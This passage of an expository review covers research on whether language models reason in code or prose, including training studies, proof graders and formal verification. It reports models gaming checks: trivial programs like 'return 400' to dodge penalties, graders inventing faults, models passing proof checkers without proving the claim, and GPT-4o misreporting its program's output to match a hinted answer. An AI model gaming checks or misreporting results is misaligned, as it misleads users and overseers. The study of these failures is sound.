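While PIPS picks code or prose for each problem, Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, tries several approaches on the same puzzle and chooses among the answers. His system makes up to 29 attempts with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model reasons in text in eight attempts, works from a picture of the grids in ten, and writes a program in 11. The first eight attempts the system runs are a mixture of text and code, and if they largely agree, it skips the rest.

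Land first tried selecting answers with a model judge that scored how logical each attempt's reasoning was. This failed because a rule can be logical and fit every example but still miss something new in the test grid, as `first_rule` does. In the final version, three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the attempts together, including the reasoning and code. Each copy names a first choice, worth two points, and a second choice, worth one. The system submits the two grids with the most points. The judges can also combine parts of several attempts into a new answer, which solved one extra test grid.

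The system scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the organisers keep private, at $38.99 per puzzle. When ARC Prize announced the result in February 2026, the best score for a model alone was 54.2%.

Land's detailed results come from a single run on the public puzzles, which he had also used to tune the system. The system solved 128 of 167 test grids. Excluding one grid solved by a combined answer, the judges' choices solved seven more grids than the two most common answers would have. On one of these seven, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong grid and eight on another, but the judges chose the only correct attempt. For 17 grids, however, the judges passed over a correct answer. In one such puzzle, the examples show water flowing downwards, and the test grid adds walls that block it. The judges dismissed the few attempts that handled the walls correctly.

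All 29 attempts were available for 130 of the test grids. Code alone solved seven of these, images alone solved six and text alone solved two. Land's counts also imply that code solved 11 more grids than text and seven more than images. However, code had the most attempts, and the models could run and correct their programs before answering.

One puzzle required following the edges of shapes, and only code solved it. In another, the rule was to enlarge a small part of the grid. Seven of the ten image attempts solved it, but only one of the eight text attempts and none of the 11 programs did. Enlarging part of a grid takes only a few lines of Python, so the models that wrote programs probably missed the rule rather than being unable to express it.

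## Training models to choose between code and prose

Land's system tries text, images and code on the same puzzle, which uses compute for all three. A model that could pick the right approach for each problem would need only one. Because models often choose badly, several groups have tried to train them to choose better. Their results are also evidence about why models reason in prose. If a short period of training gets a model to write programs, its preference for prose probably comes from earlier training rather than from a limit on its abilities.

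The researchers used two main kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to produce responses that earn higher rewards. The rewards in these studies depend almost entirely on the final answer, so a model can earn them with a program that solves the problem or with one that prints an answer the model found in prose.

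### A small model that guides a larger one

Yongchao Chen, who also led the GPT Code Interpreter study, published *CodeSteer* with colleagues at the ICML conference in 2025. They left GPT-4o unchanged and trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to advise it. The small model reads the question and recommends code or prose. After GPT-4o answers, the small model either accepts the answer or gives new advice, such as switching to prose or using a better search method. The exchange can last up to five rounds.

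Two checkers help the small model evaluate each answer. One is a fixed script that scores GPT-4o's code for features such as loops, searches and permutations. If the score is below 2, the script warns that the code may be too simple to compute the solution, which is a sign of text-like code. The other prompts GPT-4o to write a separate program that tests the answer against the conditions in the question.

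To create training examples, the researchers had GPT-4o play both roles on 28 tasks and kept about 12,000 conversations that ended in a correct answer. The small model first learned to imitate the advice in them. It then learned from about 5,500 pairs of alternative advice, where one piece of advice in each pair had led to better results than the other. A conversation that ended correctly in round *i* scored 15 − *i*, and one that ended wrongly scored −*i*. A correct answer in round 2 scored 13, regardless of how GPT-4o reached it.

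The researchers tested the system on new problems from those 28 tasks and on nine other tasks. They can adjust the difficulty of all 37. In the averages below, each score is relative to that of the best method for that task.

| | Average, 37 tasks | Game of 24 | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question only | 53.3 | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason and then write code | 69.6 | 11% | 100% |
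| GPT-4o with OpenAI's code interpreter | 70.5 | 18% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, with a trained model choosing code or prose once | 77.9 | 43% | 100% |
| GPT-4o with CodeSteer | 86.4 | 93% | 95% |
| o1, without code execution | 82.7 | 80% | 43% |

Telling GPT-4o to write code every time achieves about half of the rise in average score, from 53.3 to 86.4, highlighted in the abstract. The rest comes from choosing between code and prose, repeating the advice and checking the answers. Removing the script that looks for overly simple code lowered the average to 77.3, and removing the answer checker lowered it to 75.0. On the nine tasks it had not trained on, the system averaged 81.3, compared with 61.9 for the code interpreter.

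The same advice helped other models. On five of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rose from 29.1 to 92.0 and GPT-3.5's from 8.6 to 42.3, although GPT-3.5's score on a card game fell from 25% to 9%. Even o1 improved on all five tasks it was tested on, rising from 57% to 95% on one that resembles the Game of 24.

Training did not fully correct the choice between code and prose. When GPT-4o always wrote code, it did slightly better at multiplication than CodeSteer. The researchers report that CodeSteer sometimes chose prose on problems of medium complexity and got the answer wrong. GPT-4o had made the same mistake on mid-sized multiplications, and the researchers had blamed overconfidence.

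### Rewarding correct answers

Other researchers trained the model that solves the problems. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math, a family of small mathematics models. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, and the model could run one program per problem. Over the first 100 training steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%.

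The version with 7 billion parameters solved 43.3% of the problems from the 2024 AIME competition, about 14 points more than a version trained without the tool. This set has only 30 problems, so the gap is about four of them. (The paper also gives an average of 62.1% over five test sets, but the five scores it lists average 56.1%.)

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, to imitate written solutions in which they had replaced hand calculations with code and its output. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using the same reward of 1 or −1. They tested the model 32 times on each AIME problem, which makes their results more reliable.

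| Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024 | Correct |
|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7% |
| After imitating solutions with code | 40.9% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning, with code | 67.0% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning, in prose only | 40.0% |

By the end of reinforcement learning, nearly 98% of responses contained code. The programs had become almost five times as long and started earlier in the response. The responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, which Feng and colleagues attribute partly to code replacing long written calculations.

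Neither reward included a bonus for writing code, so the models presumably wrote more of it because it led to correct answers more often. This is the strongest evidence that training can change the models' tendency to reason in prose. By the end of the ReTool training, almost every response contained code, so the model can't have answered many of the harder AIME problems in prose alone.

However, a model that uses code 98% of the time has learned to use it almost always rather than to choose between code and prose. The models could also use code before reinforcement learning began. Qwen2.5-Math already did so in 40% of its responses, and Feng and colleagues' model had been trained on examples of code use.

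*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) reports that code use fell early in training before rising sharply. A likely reason is that a model's first programs often fail, so prose initially earns more reward. In that study, over 90% of the correct responses that used code ran only one program.

Training can also make a model use code in more of its responses but write fewer code blocks per response on average. In *CoRT* (2025), later retitled *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, one version of the training raised the share of responses with code from 86% to over 95%, while the average number of code blocks per response fell from 4.4 to about 3.5.

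### Training on more than mathematics

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked beyond competition mathematics, which is a narrow test. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, a follow-up to CodeSteer, they trained Qwen2.5 models on 107 reasoning and planning tasks and tested them on 37 others. The models could run up to eight programs per problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 1. Following the required format added 0.1 and breaking it subtracted 0.1, as did taking more than six turns.

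| Qwen2.5-14B on the 37 test tasks | Correct |
|---|---|
| Prose only | 44.1% |
| Told to reason and then write code | 47.0% |
| Free to use the interpreter, no training | 44.4% |
| After imitating GPT-4o's successful solutions | 60.1% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning as well | 63.6% |
| With the most useful problems first | 72.4% |

Before training, the model gained almost nothing from having the interpreter. On the 107 training tasks, it scored lower with the interpreter (35.9%) than in prose (40.8%). A model evidently needs to learn when and how to use a tool to benefit from it. After training, the model slightly outscored GPT-4o with OpenAI's interpreter, which got 70.9%.

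Chen and colleagues took the examples from GPT-4o, which often chose badly between code and prose when left to itself. They used prompts that encouraged different methods, including some that forced it to switch between text and code, and kept only solutions with correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model improved less when trained on the same number of examples using only prose or only code than when trained on a mixture, so the gain didn't come only from practising similar problems.

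Reinforcement learning was much less effective on many tasks at once than on a single task. The method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the answers are all wrong or all right, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from the question.

Chen and colleagues estimated how useful each problem would be for training by having the model answer it 20 times, using prose, code or both. If *p* is the share of correct answers, the usefulness score is 4*p*(1 − *p*). A problem with ten correct answers scores 1, while one with a single correct answer scores 0.19. Training started with the highest-scoring problems and added the others later.

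This also suggests why a model might keep using prose on hard problems. If it never writes a successful program for them, rewarding correct answers can't teach it to use code. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did little for the 14-billion-parameter model unless the model first imitated solutions that used code.

In one Blocksworld example, the trained model writes a search program that runs out of time. It then switches to a faster search, finds a sequence of moves and writes another program to check it. In the GPT Code Interpreter study, GPT-4o mostly answered such problems in prose.

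### Whether long reasoning traces discourage code

Reasoning models learn to write long traces, mostly in prose, which might make them less likely to write programs. Chen and colleagues compared models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long traces with ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

| Correct on the 37 test tasks | Prose | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 32.2% | 41.5% |
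| Trained on R1's traces, 7 billion | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 44.1% | 47.0% |
| Trained on R1's traces, 14 billion | 40.1% | 43.4% |

They conclude that the ordinary models are better, particularly at solving tasks with code. This holds for the smaller pair, which differs by 12.8 points in code and 4.3 in prose. The larger pair differs by about four points in both, so the R1 traces don't seem to have harmed code in particular. The table also shows only how accurate the models were when told to write code, not how often they would choose to write it.

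Feng and colleagues got the opposite result with larger models. Their method raised a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces to 72.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 67.0% when it started from an ordinary Qwen2.5 model. The tasks also differed, so it isn't clear whether model size or the tasks explain the opposite results. At least at that size, earlier training on long prose traces did not stop a model from learning to use code.

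It could still make models turn to code late, a habit that *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* describes in reasoning models. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, training made code appear earlier, so training may be able to change this habit too.

### Learning from five problems

A model may not need further training. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, improved four ordinary models by adding two worked examples to their prompts. Their method, CodeAdapt, lets a model alternate between prose and code for up to ten steps. The method uses five practice problems for each task and software that scores the model's answers.

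The model attempts each of five practice problems six times. The three best attempts at each problem then serve as examples for the other four, and the researchers measure how much each example helps. They keep the two most helpful examples that come from different problems. The process takes about 90 attempts per task, and running it for all eight tasks cost less than $25 per model.

| Average of four models | All eight tasks | Countdown | AIME |
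|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, prose | 46.6 | 39.7% | 35.0% |
| Ordinary models, code available | 48.3 | 31.3% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary models, CodeAdapt | 66.5 | 89.5% | 48.8% |
| Matching reasoning models, prose | 61.9 | 81.6% | 71.8% |

In Countdown, which is similar to the Game of 24 but larger, the model has to combine the numbers from 1 to 10 to reach a target. The models did worse when they had code available, but two good examples more than doubled their scores. They could already write suitable programs but rarely did so without an example, which supports the idea that the problem was partly habit.

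The comparison with reasoning models is uneven because those models had neither code nor examples, though they still did far better on AIME. In the fairest test of code, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash received examples chosen in the same way but without code. DeepSeek averaged 50.1 with prose examples and 70.1 with CodeAdapt, and Gemini averaged 53.5 and 68.0.

Zhang and colleagues chose examples by how well they transfer to other problems, because a correct solution may rely on luck or on a trick that works only once. A model can't learn how to solve the next problem from a program that just returns 36. When they chose examples only by how well each solved its own problem, the average score fell from 66.5 to 61.7. DeepSeek V3's score on Countdown fell from 71.6% to 14.7%, though the other three models' scores changed much less.

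They also estimated that about 80% of Gemini's reasoning on logic grid puzzles took place in code, compared with 20% on AIME and 10% on a task about choosing unrelated words. The model adapted to the kind of problem, but these figures don't show that it adapted to difficulty. AIME is hard, but so are some of the logic puzzles, and the figures don't separate easy problems from hard ones within a task.

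### Correct answers from the wrong kind of program

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the programs are doing more of the solving. One problem in *ReTool* asks for the greatest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. Before reinforcement learning, the model worked in prose and chose 5624. This number meets the condition, but 5694 does too. After training, the model found 5694 with a program that tried possible digits from the highest down. A simpler version of such a search is:

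```python
def meets_condition(n):
    digits = str(n)
    for i in range(4):
        changed = digits[:i] + "1" + digits[i + 1:]
        if int(changed) % 7 != 0:
            return False
    return True

for n in range(9999, 999, -1):
    if meets_condition(n):
        print(n)
        break
```

If the model had only run `meets_condition(5624)`, the program would have returned `True` and the final answer would still have been wrong. If it had guessed 5694 in prose and checked that, it would have earned the same reward as the search, because the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

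Rewarding code that runs doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever a program failed, but this didn't improve accuracy. They suspect the penalty encouraged the model to write very simple code, and a program like `return 400` would always avoid it. Feng and colleagues left out a reward for running code partly to keep the model from exploiting it.

Some studies measure more than the amount of code. Li and colleagues found that the proportion of code that came before the final answer rose during training. This measure excludes programs that only check a finished answer. Feng and colleagues used another model to classify each program's purpose. The main purposes were calculation and checking, though they became more varied after training. Much of the planning may therefore have stayed in prose, which is reasonable if the program does the part that needs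 computing.

CodeSteer's script is the most direct attempt to discourage text-like code. But it checks for features such as loops, and a program can contain a loop without using it to solve the problem. The paper doesn't report how many of GPT-4o's programs were text-like before and after, so the accuracy gains can't show how much the script reduced text-like code.

*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, June 2026) examined what successful models do when they reason with code. Stronger models more often checked intermediate results, revised failed attempts, worked backwards from the goal and used words such as "wait" and "check". All the models broke problems into smaller parts.

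These are correlations, so the researchers also tried to induce the behaviours. When a model was about to stop reasoning, they replaced its stop signal with a word such as "wait". This helped with mathematics, ordering and optimization, but had mixed results on spatial, logical and search problems. They then added the behaviours to the training method from *ReTool*. This improved two of three models. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.3% in supervised fine-tuning and 10.7% in reinforcement learning, while Qwen3-8B did worse than with the standard training.

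Checking and revising are useful, but they don't mean that a program finds the answer. GPT-4o-mini's text-like code in the Game of 24 would seem to count as both checking and revising.

### Whether newer models still favour prose

In one example, Chen and colleagues told GPT-5 to use code, and it wrote a program that produced the correct solution but stayed with the wrong answer from its prose reasoning. They call this overconfidence. One example can't show how often GPT-5 does this, though *When to Trust Tools?* found other models rejecting correct results from their tools.

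The figures for newer models don't show that they generally use code less as problems get harder. In Zeng and colleagues' 2026 study, some models called tools more often on complex problems and others didn't. But a count of tool calls doesn't measure how much of a solution the model worked out in prose. The reasoning models that Amonkar and colleagues studied often worked out the whole solution in prose.

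Training can also increase the share of prose in a model's output. *LEGO-RL* (August 2026) measured this share on 120 software tasks for a coding agent, a model that uses tools to read and change a program. The study counted characters outside the agent's tool calls as reasoning. During reinforcement learning, these characters rose from 22% to 39% of the output in one software setup and from 18% to 39% in another.

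Early in training, the agent wrote proportionally less prose on harder tasks. By the end, the proportion of prose was nearly the same at every level of difficulty. Neither result fits the claim that models turn to prose when problems get hard. But the measure has two weaknesses. A task counted as hard if the agent succeeded in few of its eight attempts, so difficulty depended on the agent's own results. Also, everything inside a tool call counted as action, including any reasoning the agent wrote in code comments.

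## Checking the logic behind an answer

The share of prose in a model's output shows roughly where the model reasoned, but not whether the reasoning was right. To find that out, someone has to check the program, the prose or both. Different checks find different faults, as a small change to the 400 example from the first section shows. The task is still to count the integers from 1 to 1000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The model again reasons in comments and returns a constant, but this time the comments contain a mistake:

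```python
def flawed_comment(limit):
    # 500 of the integers are even and 200 are multiples of 5.
    # Take both groups away from 1000 to get the answer.
    return 400
```

The comments don't add back the 100 multiples of 10, which belong to both groups. Following the comments gives 300, but the program correctly returns 400.

### Four checks on the same program

| Check | Result | What it shows |
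|---|---|---|
| Compare the answer with 400 | They match | The answer is right |
| Delete the comments | Only `return 400` remains | The program computes nothing |
| Run it with a limit of 1200 | 400 instead of 480 | The answer doesn't depend on the limit |
| Grade the comments step by step | The argument leads to 300 | The stated reasoning is wrong |

Comparing final answers is the usual way to score a model, and it finds nothing wrong here.

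Deleting the comments can't change any program's output, so there is no point in comparing outputs before and after. Deleting them helps only by making the remaining code easier to judge, and the syntax-tree classifier built by Al-Khalili and colleagues does much the same automatically. The deletion also doesn't show whether the model needed the comments to write the program.

Rerunning the program works only if the tester picks a suitable input. The correct count for a limit of 999 is also 400, because 1000 doesn't belong in the count, so a tester who tried 999 would see nothing wrong. The tester also needs to know the right answer for the new limit, or at least how the answer should change. In this problem, the integers to count are those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and any ten consecutive integers include exactly four of them. Raising the limit by 10 should therefore raise the answer by 4,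 which a tester can check without knowing the correct count for either limit.

Serious test sets use many more inputs. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that generate test inputs for 1,006 competitive-programming problems. The resulting tests averaged 246 per problem and ran 99.6% of the lines in the reference solutions. Even so, tests only check a program on the inputs they include.

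No input would reveal the missing 100, because `flawed_comment` fails at 1200 just as `by_comment` does, even though the comments in `by_comment` were sound. Grading the comments is the only way to find the mistake, and the grader has to notice an omission, since everything in the first comment is true. The mistake also needn't affect the code. If the body of `by_formula` followed these comments, the program would be right for every limit, and the grader would still be right to object to the comments.

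### Translating prose into logic

A grader can check the comments above by redoing a sum, but most prose arguments also depend on facts and rules. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step of a model's chain of thought into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. It then uses Z3, the solver from the scheduling experiments, to check whether each step follows from what came before. (Yu Feng, the lead author, is not the Feng who led *ReTool*.)

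If a step follows, the system accepts it. If it contradicts an earlier statement, the system reports a contradiction. Often a step does neither, because people and models leave out what seems obvious. A language model then looks for the missing premises in the source text or in common sense, and Z3 checks whether the step follows with them included. If it still doesn't, the system calls it "ungrounded". If the model repeatedly fails to put a step into logic, the system calls it "untranslatable".

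In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step in the reasoning is that he is at most 18. This doesn't follow from his year of birth alone, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. According to the source document, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie lives with his father, so it follows that he qualifies.

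According to Feng and colleagues, the system would report a contradiction if the step were "Charlie is at most 15." That seems to be a mistake, because the added premise only sets an upper limit of 18, which doesn't rule out his being 15 or younger. The system would instead reject the step as ungrounded. To find a contradiction, it would need another premise giving his minimum age. A translation that supports a correct step can therefore still lack the premises needed to refute a false one.

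Feng and colleagues tested the system on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

| | Arguments that passed | Correct answers among those | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ, biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA, tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Answers that passed the check were much more likely to be correct on the logic puzzles, but only slightly more likely on the biomedical questions. These figures compare the system's verdicts with final answers, so they don't measure how often it misjudged an argument. A flawed argument that passed counted as a success if its answer was right.

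Most arguments failed, including most of those that led to correct answers. On tax law, 80% of the answers were right, but only 13.2% were right and came with an argument that passed. Ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failing. Some of these arguments may have been bad, and in others the model may not have found the premise that a lawyer would have supplied. When the researchers switched off the search for premises, the share that passed fell to 3.3% on the logic puzzles and 0.6% on tax law, so very few of the arguments were complete as written.

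The added premises need checking too, because a well-chosen false premise can support almost any conclusion. Feng and colleagues used a model to rate them, and it rated 84% of the common-sense premises acceptable on tax law and 93% on the biomedical questions.

They also gave the system's objections back to Claude and let it revise its reasoning. The share of arguments that passed rose from 45% to 60% on the logic puzzles and from 15% to 25% on tax law. The share of correct answers changed little, falling by 1.7 points on the puzzles and rising by 1.4 on tax law. Claude may have repaired arguments for answers that were already right, or learned from the objections how to phrase an argument so that it passes.

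Feng and colleagues acknowledge that Z3 can show only that the translated argument follows from the translated premises. The translation itself goes unchecked, as it does in program-aided reasoning. With `flawed_comment`, for example, a model that has learned the usual method might add the missing 100 while translating, and Z3 would then verify an argument that the comments don't contain.

### Training a model to grade proofs

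The other approach is to leave the argument in prose and train a model to grade it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematical proofs. The grader reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and lists any faults. It then gives a score of 1 if the proof is complete, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. They then used reinforcement learning to train a grader. The reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s′* was the grader's score and *s* was the mathematicians' score, so a grader that gave 0.5 to a proof worth 0 received half the maximum reward.

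A grader can earn this reward by giving the right score and inventing the faults. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented faults could now earn nothing. The average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. These ratings came from the meta-verifier, so they are weaker evidence than ratings by mathematicians would be.

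Shao and colleagues then used the grader to train a model that writes proofs. They had noticed that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws. So they also rewarded the model for assessing its own work accurately.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote many proofs, then criticised and revised them until one passed all 64 of the model's checks or the model ran out of rounds. Mathematicians marked the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks.

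Repeating a check can make up for a weak grader. If each check has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, and the checks are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But the same model runs every check, so a flaw it can't recognise will probably get through all of them. Repetition also causes more false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time, only about 4% of sound proofs will pass all 64, which is a good reason to train a grader not to report flaws that aren't there.

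### How often graders accept bad proofs

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well general-purpose models grade proofs. They collected 888 proofs that language models had written for university-level problems, and had people with doctoral training in mathematics mark the errors. They didn't test DeepSeekMath-V2. The last column of the table counts a rejection only if a model judge found that the grader's reasons matched the experts'.

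| | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. If half the proofs it checked were invalid, about 39% of those it accepted would be invalid, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 also rejected a fifth of the valid proofs.

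About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with wrong or incomplete reasons. Checking only a grader's verdicts misses these errors, just as checking only final answers misses the flawed reasoning that the grader was meant to catch.

These proofs were unusually hard to grade because Kong and colleagues had removed those that were easy for a model to judge. Models can be much better at checking other proofs. *QED* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs for open research problems and checks them with GPT-5.5. The checker accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and specialists later agreed with all 17 decisions. If most of the other 197 were invalid, a checker that accepted a quarter of them would have let through dozens of bad proofs. However, the reported review doesn't cover the rejected proofs, so some of them may have been valid.

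Strict graders can also reject a proof for leaving out something that specialists take for granted. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a step-by-step checker caught all ten invalid proofs in a set of 21 and passed eight of the 11 valid ones. It objected to one proof for dividing by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which the stated definition allows to be zero. The human expert had relied on an unwritten convention that these entries are never zero in practice. Catching every invalid proof is encouraging, but there were only ten. A checker that missed one invalid proof in five on average would still catch all ten about 11% of the time.

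The mistake in `flawed_comment` was one omission in an otherwise correct argument. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested graders on errors of this kind in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They took correct solutions to six problems from a 2025 American olympiad and planted subtle faults, such as a lemma used without justification, to make 48 solutions. Two experts marked them out of seven. They gave the same mark on 58% and were within one point of each other on 85%, so the right grade is somewhat uncertain even for people. None of the 20 models matched the marks as closely as the experts matched each other.

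Combining prose grading with formal evidence seems to help. *FaithSieve* (2026) checks parts of a proof formally and uses the results to find the first wrong step. It reports that GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict on olympiad proofs, including where the first error was, 72.3% of the time by itself and 81.4% with this method. The proofs came from GPT-4o, a much older model, whose mistakes may be easier to find than those of current models.

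### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

All these methods test whether an argument is valid, but not whether the model reached its answer through that argument, which researchers call faithfulness. The comments in `flawed_comment` can't be the whole source of its answer, because they lead to 300. The comments in `by_comment` are valid and lead to 400, so a perfect grader would approve them even if the model had remembered the number and written the explanation afterwards.

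Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. When they hinted at a wrong answer in the prompt, models often gave that answer with a plausible argument that never mentioned the hint. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 points.

An informal experiment in 2024 tried the same thing on GPT-4o to see whether writing and running Python would protect it. The model answered 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions with and without a suggested answer in the prompt. When it reasoned in prose, the suggestion lowered its accuracy from 88.2% to 83.0%. With Python, its accuracy was higher but fell by about as much, from 95.8% to 90.7%.

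In most of the cases where GPT-4o followed the hint after writing code, the code was correct but the model misreported the result. One question asked for the probability that four students chosen at random from a class of 28 include at least two of the top three in geography. The program correctly printed about 0.0452, which is 37/819. GPT-4o then wrote that this equalled 51/3448, the answer suggested in the hint, although that fraction is about 0.0148. Running a program doesn't ensure that the model reports its output correctly. A script that takes the answer directly from the output, as the early program-aided methods did, would have prevented this error.

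It wouldn't have prevented the rarer failure, in which the program itself produced the suggested answer. On a question about coloured lamps, GPT-4o treated two dependent events as independent and got the suggested 1/2 instead of the correct 7/20. The hint may have caused this mistake, but people and models also make it without a hint, and one case isn't enough to tell whether it did here.

Faithfulness is harder to judge in newer models because they can do more without writing it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* found that most of them can multiply three-digit numbers without written steps. When such a model does write out the steps, it may not have used them to get the answer.

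An obvious test is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes. This is simple for a program. Changing `limit // 5` to `limit // 4` in `by_formula` changes the output, so the output depends on that line. For prose, a researcher can change the 500 in a model's reasoning to 600 and let the model continue. If the model still concludes 400, the answer alone doesn't show whether it ignored the written steps or noticed the mistake and corrected it.

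Hiding the values in a problem until the program runs, as Amonkar and colleagues did, avoids this difficulty. The program's output must then come from its own computation, though that computation can still be wrong.

### Specifications, programs and proofs

Hiding the values or changing the inputs tests a program on only some cases, while a formal proof can cover every case. The proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do, and a checker that confirms the program meets it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the goal in *Goedel-Code-Prover* as ∀*x*, *P*(*x*) → *Q*(*x*, *C*(*x*)), meaning that for every input *x* that satisfies the precondition *P*, the output of program *C* must satisfy the postcondition *Q*.

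Here is `by_loop` from the first section, rewritten for illustration in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. `:=` sets a variable, `&&` means "and", and a `nat` is a non-negative whole number.

```
function Count(limit: nat): nat {
  if limit == 0 then 0
  else Count(limit - 1) +
       (if limit % 2 != 0 && limit % 5 != 0 then 1 else 0)
}

method ByLoop(limit: nat) returns (count: nat)
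  ensures count == Count(limit)
{
  count := 0;
  var n := 0;
  while n < limit
    invariant n <= limit
    invariant count == Count(n)
  {
    n := n + 1;
    if n % 2 != 0 && n % 5 != 0 { count := count + 1; }
  }
}
```

The function `Count` and the line beginning with `ensures` are the specification. The only precondition is that the limit is a `nat`. The lines beginning with `invariant` supply the proof, and the rest of the loop and the two lines before it are the program. An invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. At the start, `count` and `n` are both 0, and `Count(0)` is 0. Each pass raises `n` by 1 and adds 1 to `count` exactly when the definition does. When the loop stops, `n` equals the limit, so `count` equals `Count(limit)`. Dafny checks this argument for all limits at once.

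`return 400` could not pass, because it is wrong for a limit of 1200. But Dafny cannot check whether `Count` is what the user wanted. If a model misread the question and wrote "or" instead of "and" in both the specification and the program, the proof would still succeed. The question still has to be translated correctly, but a person only has to check a short definition instead of the whole program.

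### AlgoVeri and VeriContest

Two benchmarks from the first half of 2026 measured how well models can write such proofs. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) uses 77 textbook algorithms for tasks such as sorting and finding paths through networks. Experts wrote matching specifications for Dafny, Verus (which checks Rust programs) and Lean (a proof assistant that mathematicians also use). The models had to write both the program and the proof, and could revise them after seeing the errors the checker reported.

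When the checker accepted a solution, a model judge also read it to check whether it implemented the algorithm the task described. The table gives the scores before and after this second check. GPT-5.3 Codex had 8 rounds of revision and Gemini 3 Flash had 15.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | | | |
| Checker accepted the solution | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
| Judge accepted it too | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
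| **GPT-5.3 Codex** | | | |
| Checker accepted the solution | 49.4% | 14.3% | 23.4% |
| Judge accepted it too | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

In Dafny, the judge rejected 12 of the 43 solutions by Gemini that the checker had accepted. In Lean, it rejected 9 of the 18 by GPT-5.3 Codex. Zhao and colleagues found that the models sometimes satisfied the checker without proving the claim, and sometimes proved that a simpler algorithm than the requested one was correct.

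If a model avoids the proof, the checker's approval is no evidence that the program is correct. A proof about a simpler algorithm is still genuine, and the program will return correct results, though it may run more slowly than the user wanted. A specification for sorting, for example, requires only that the output contain the same items in order, so both fast and slow methods satisfy it. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the judge is itself a language model.

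The models did fairly well at sorting and simple data structures, but poorly at graph algorithms, where a proof has to account for the whole graph at once. Gemini's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the 15 rounds of revision. Its remaining Dafny errors were mostly logical, whereas in Verus it often failed to write valid code, and in Lean it frequently cited theorems that don't exist.

Its Lean scores are low partly because the task required so much. When Li and colleagues supplied a working program for each of the 77 Lean tasks and asked only for a proof, their specially trained small model succeeded on 62.3%. Their system breaks a proof into smaller claims. To avoid trying to prove false ones, it first tests each claim on random inputs, and discards the plan if any input makes a claim false.

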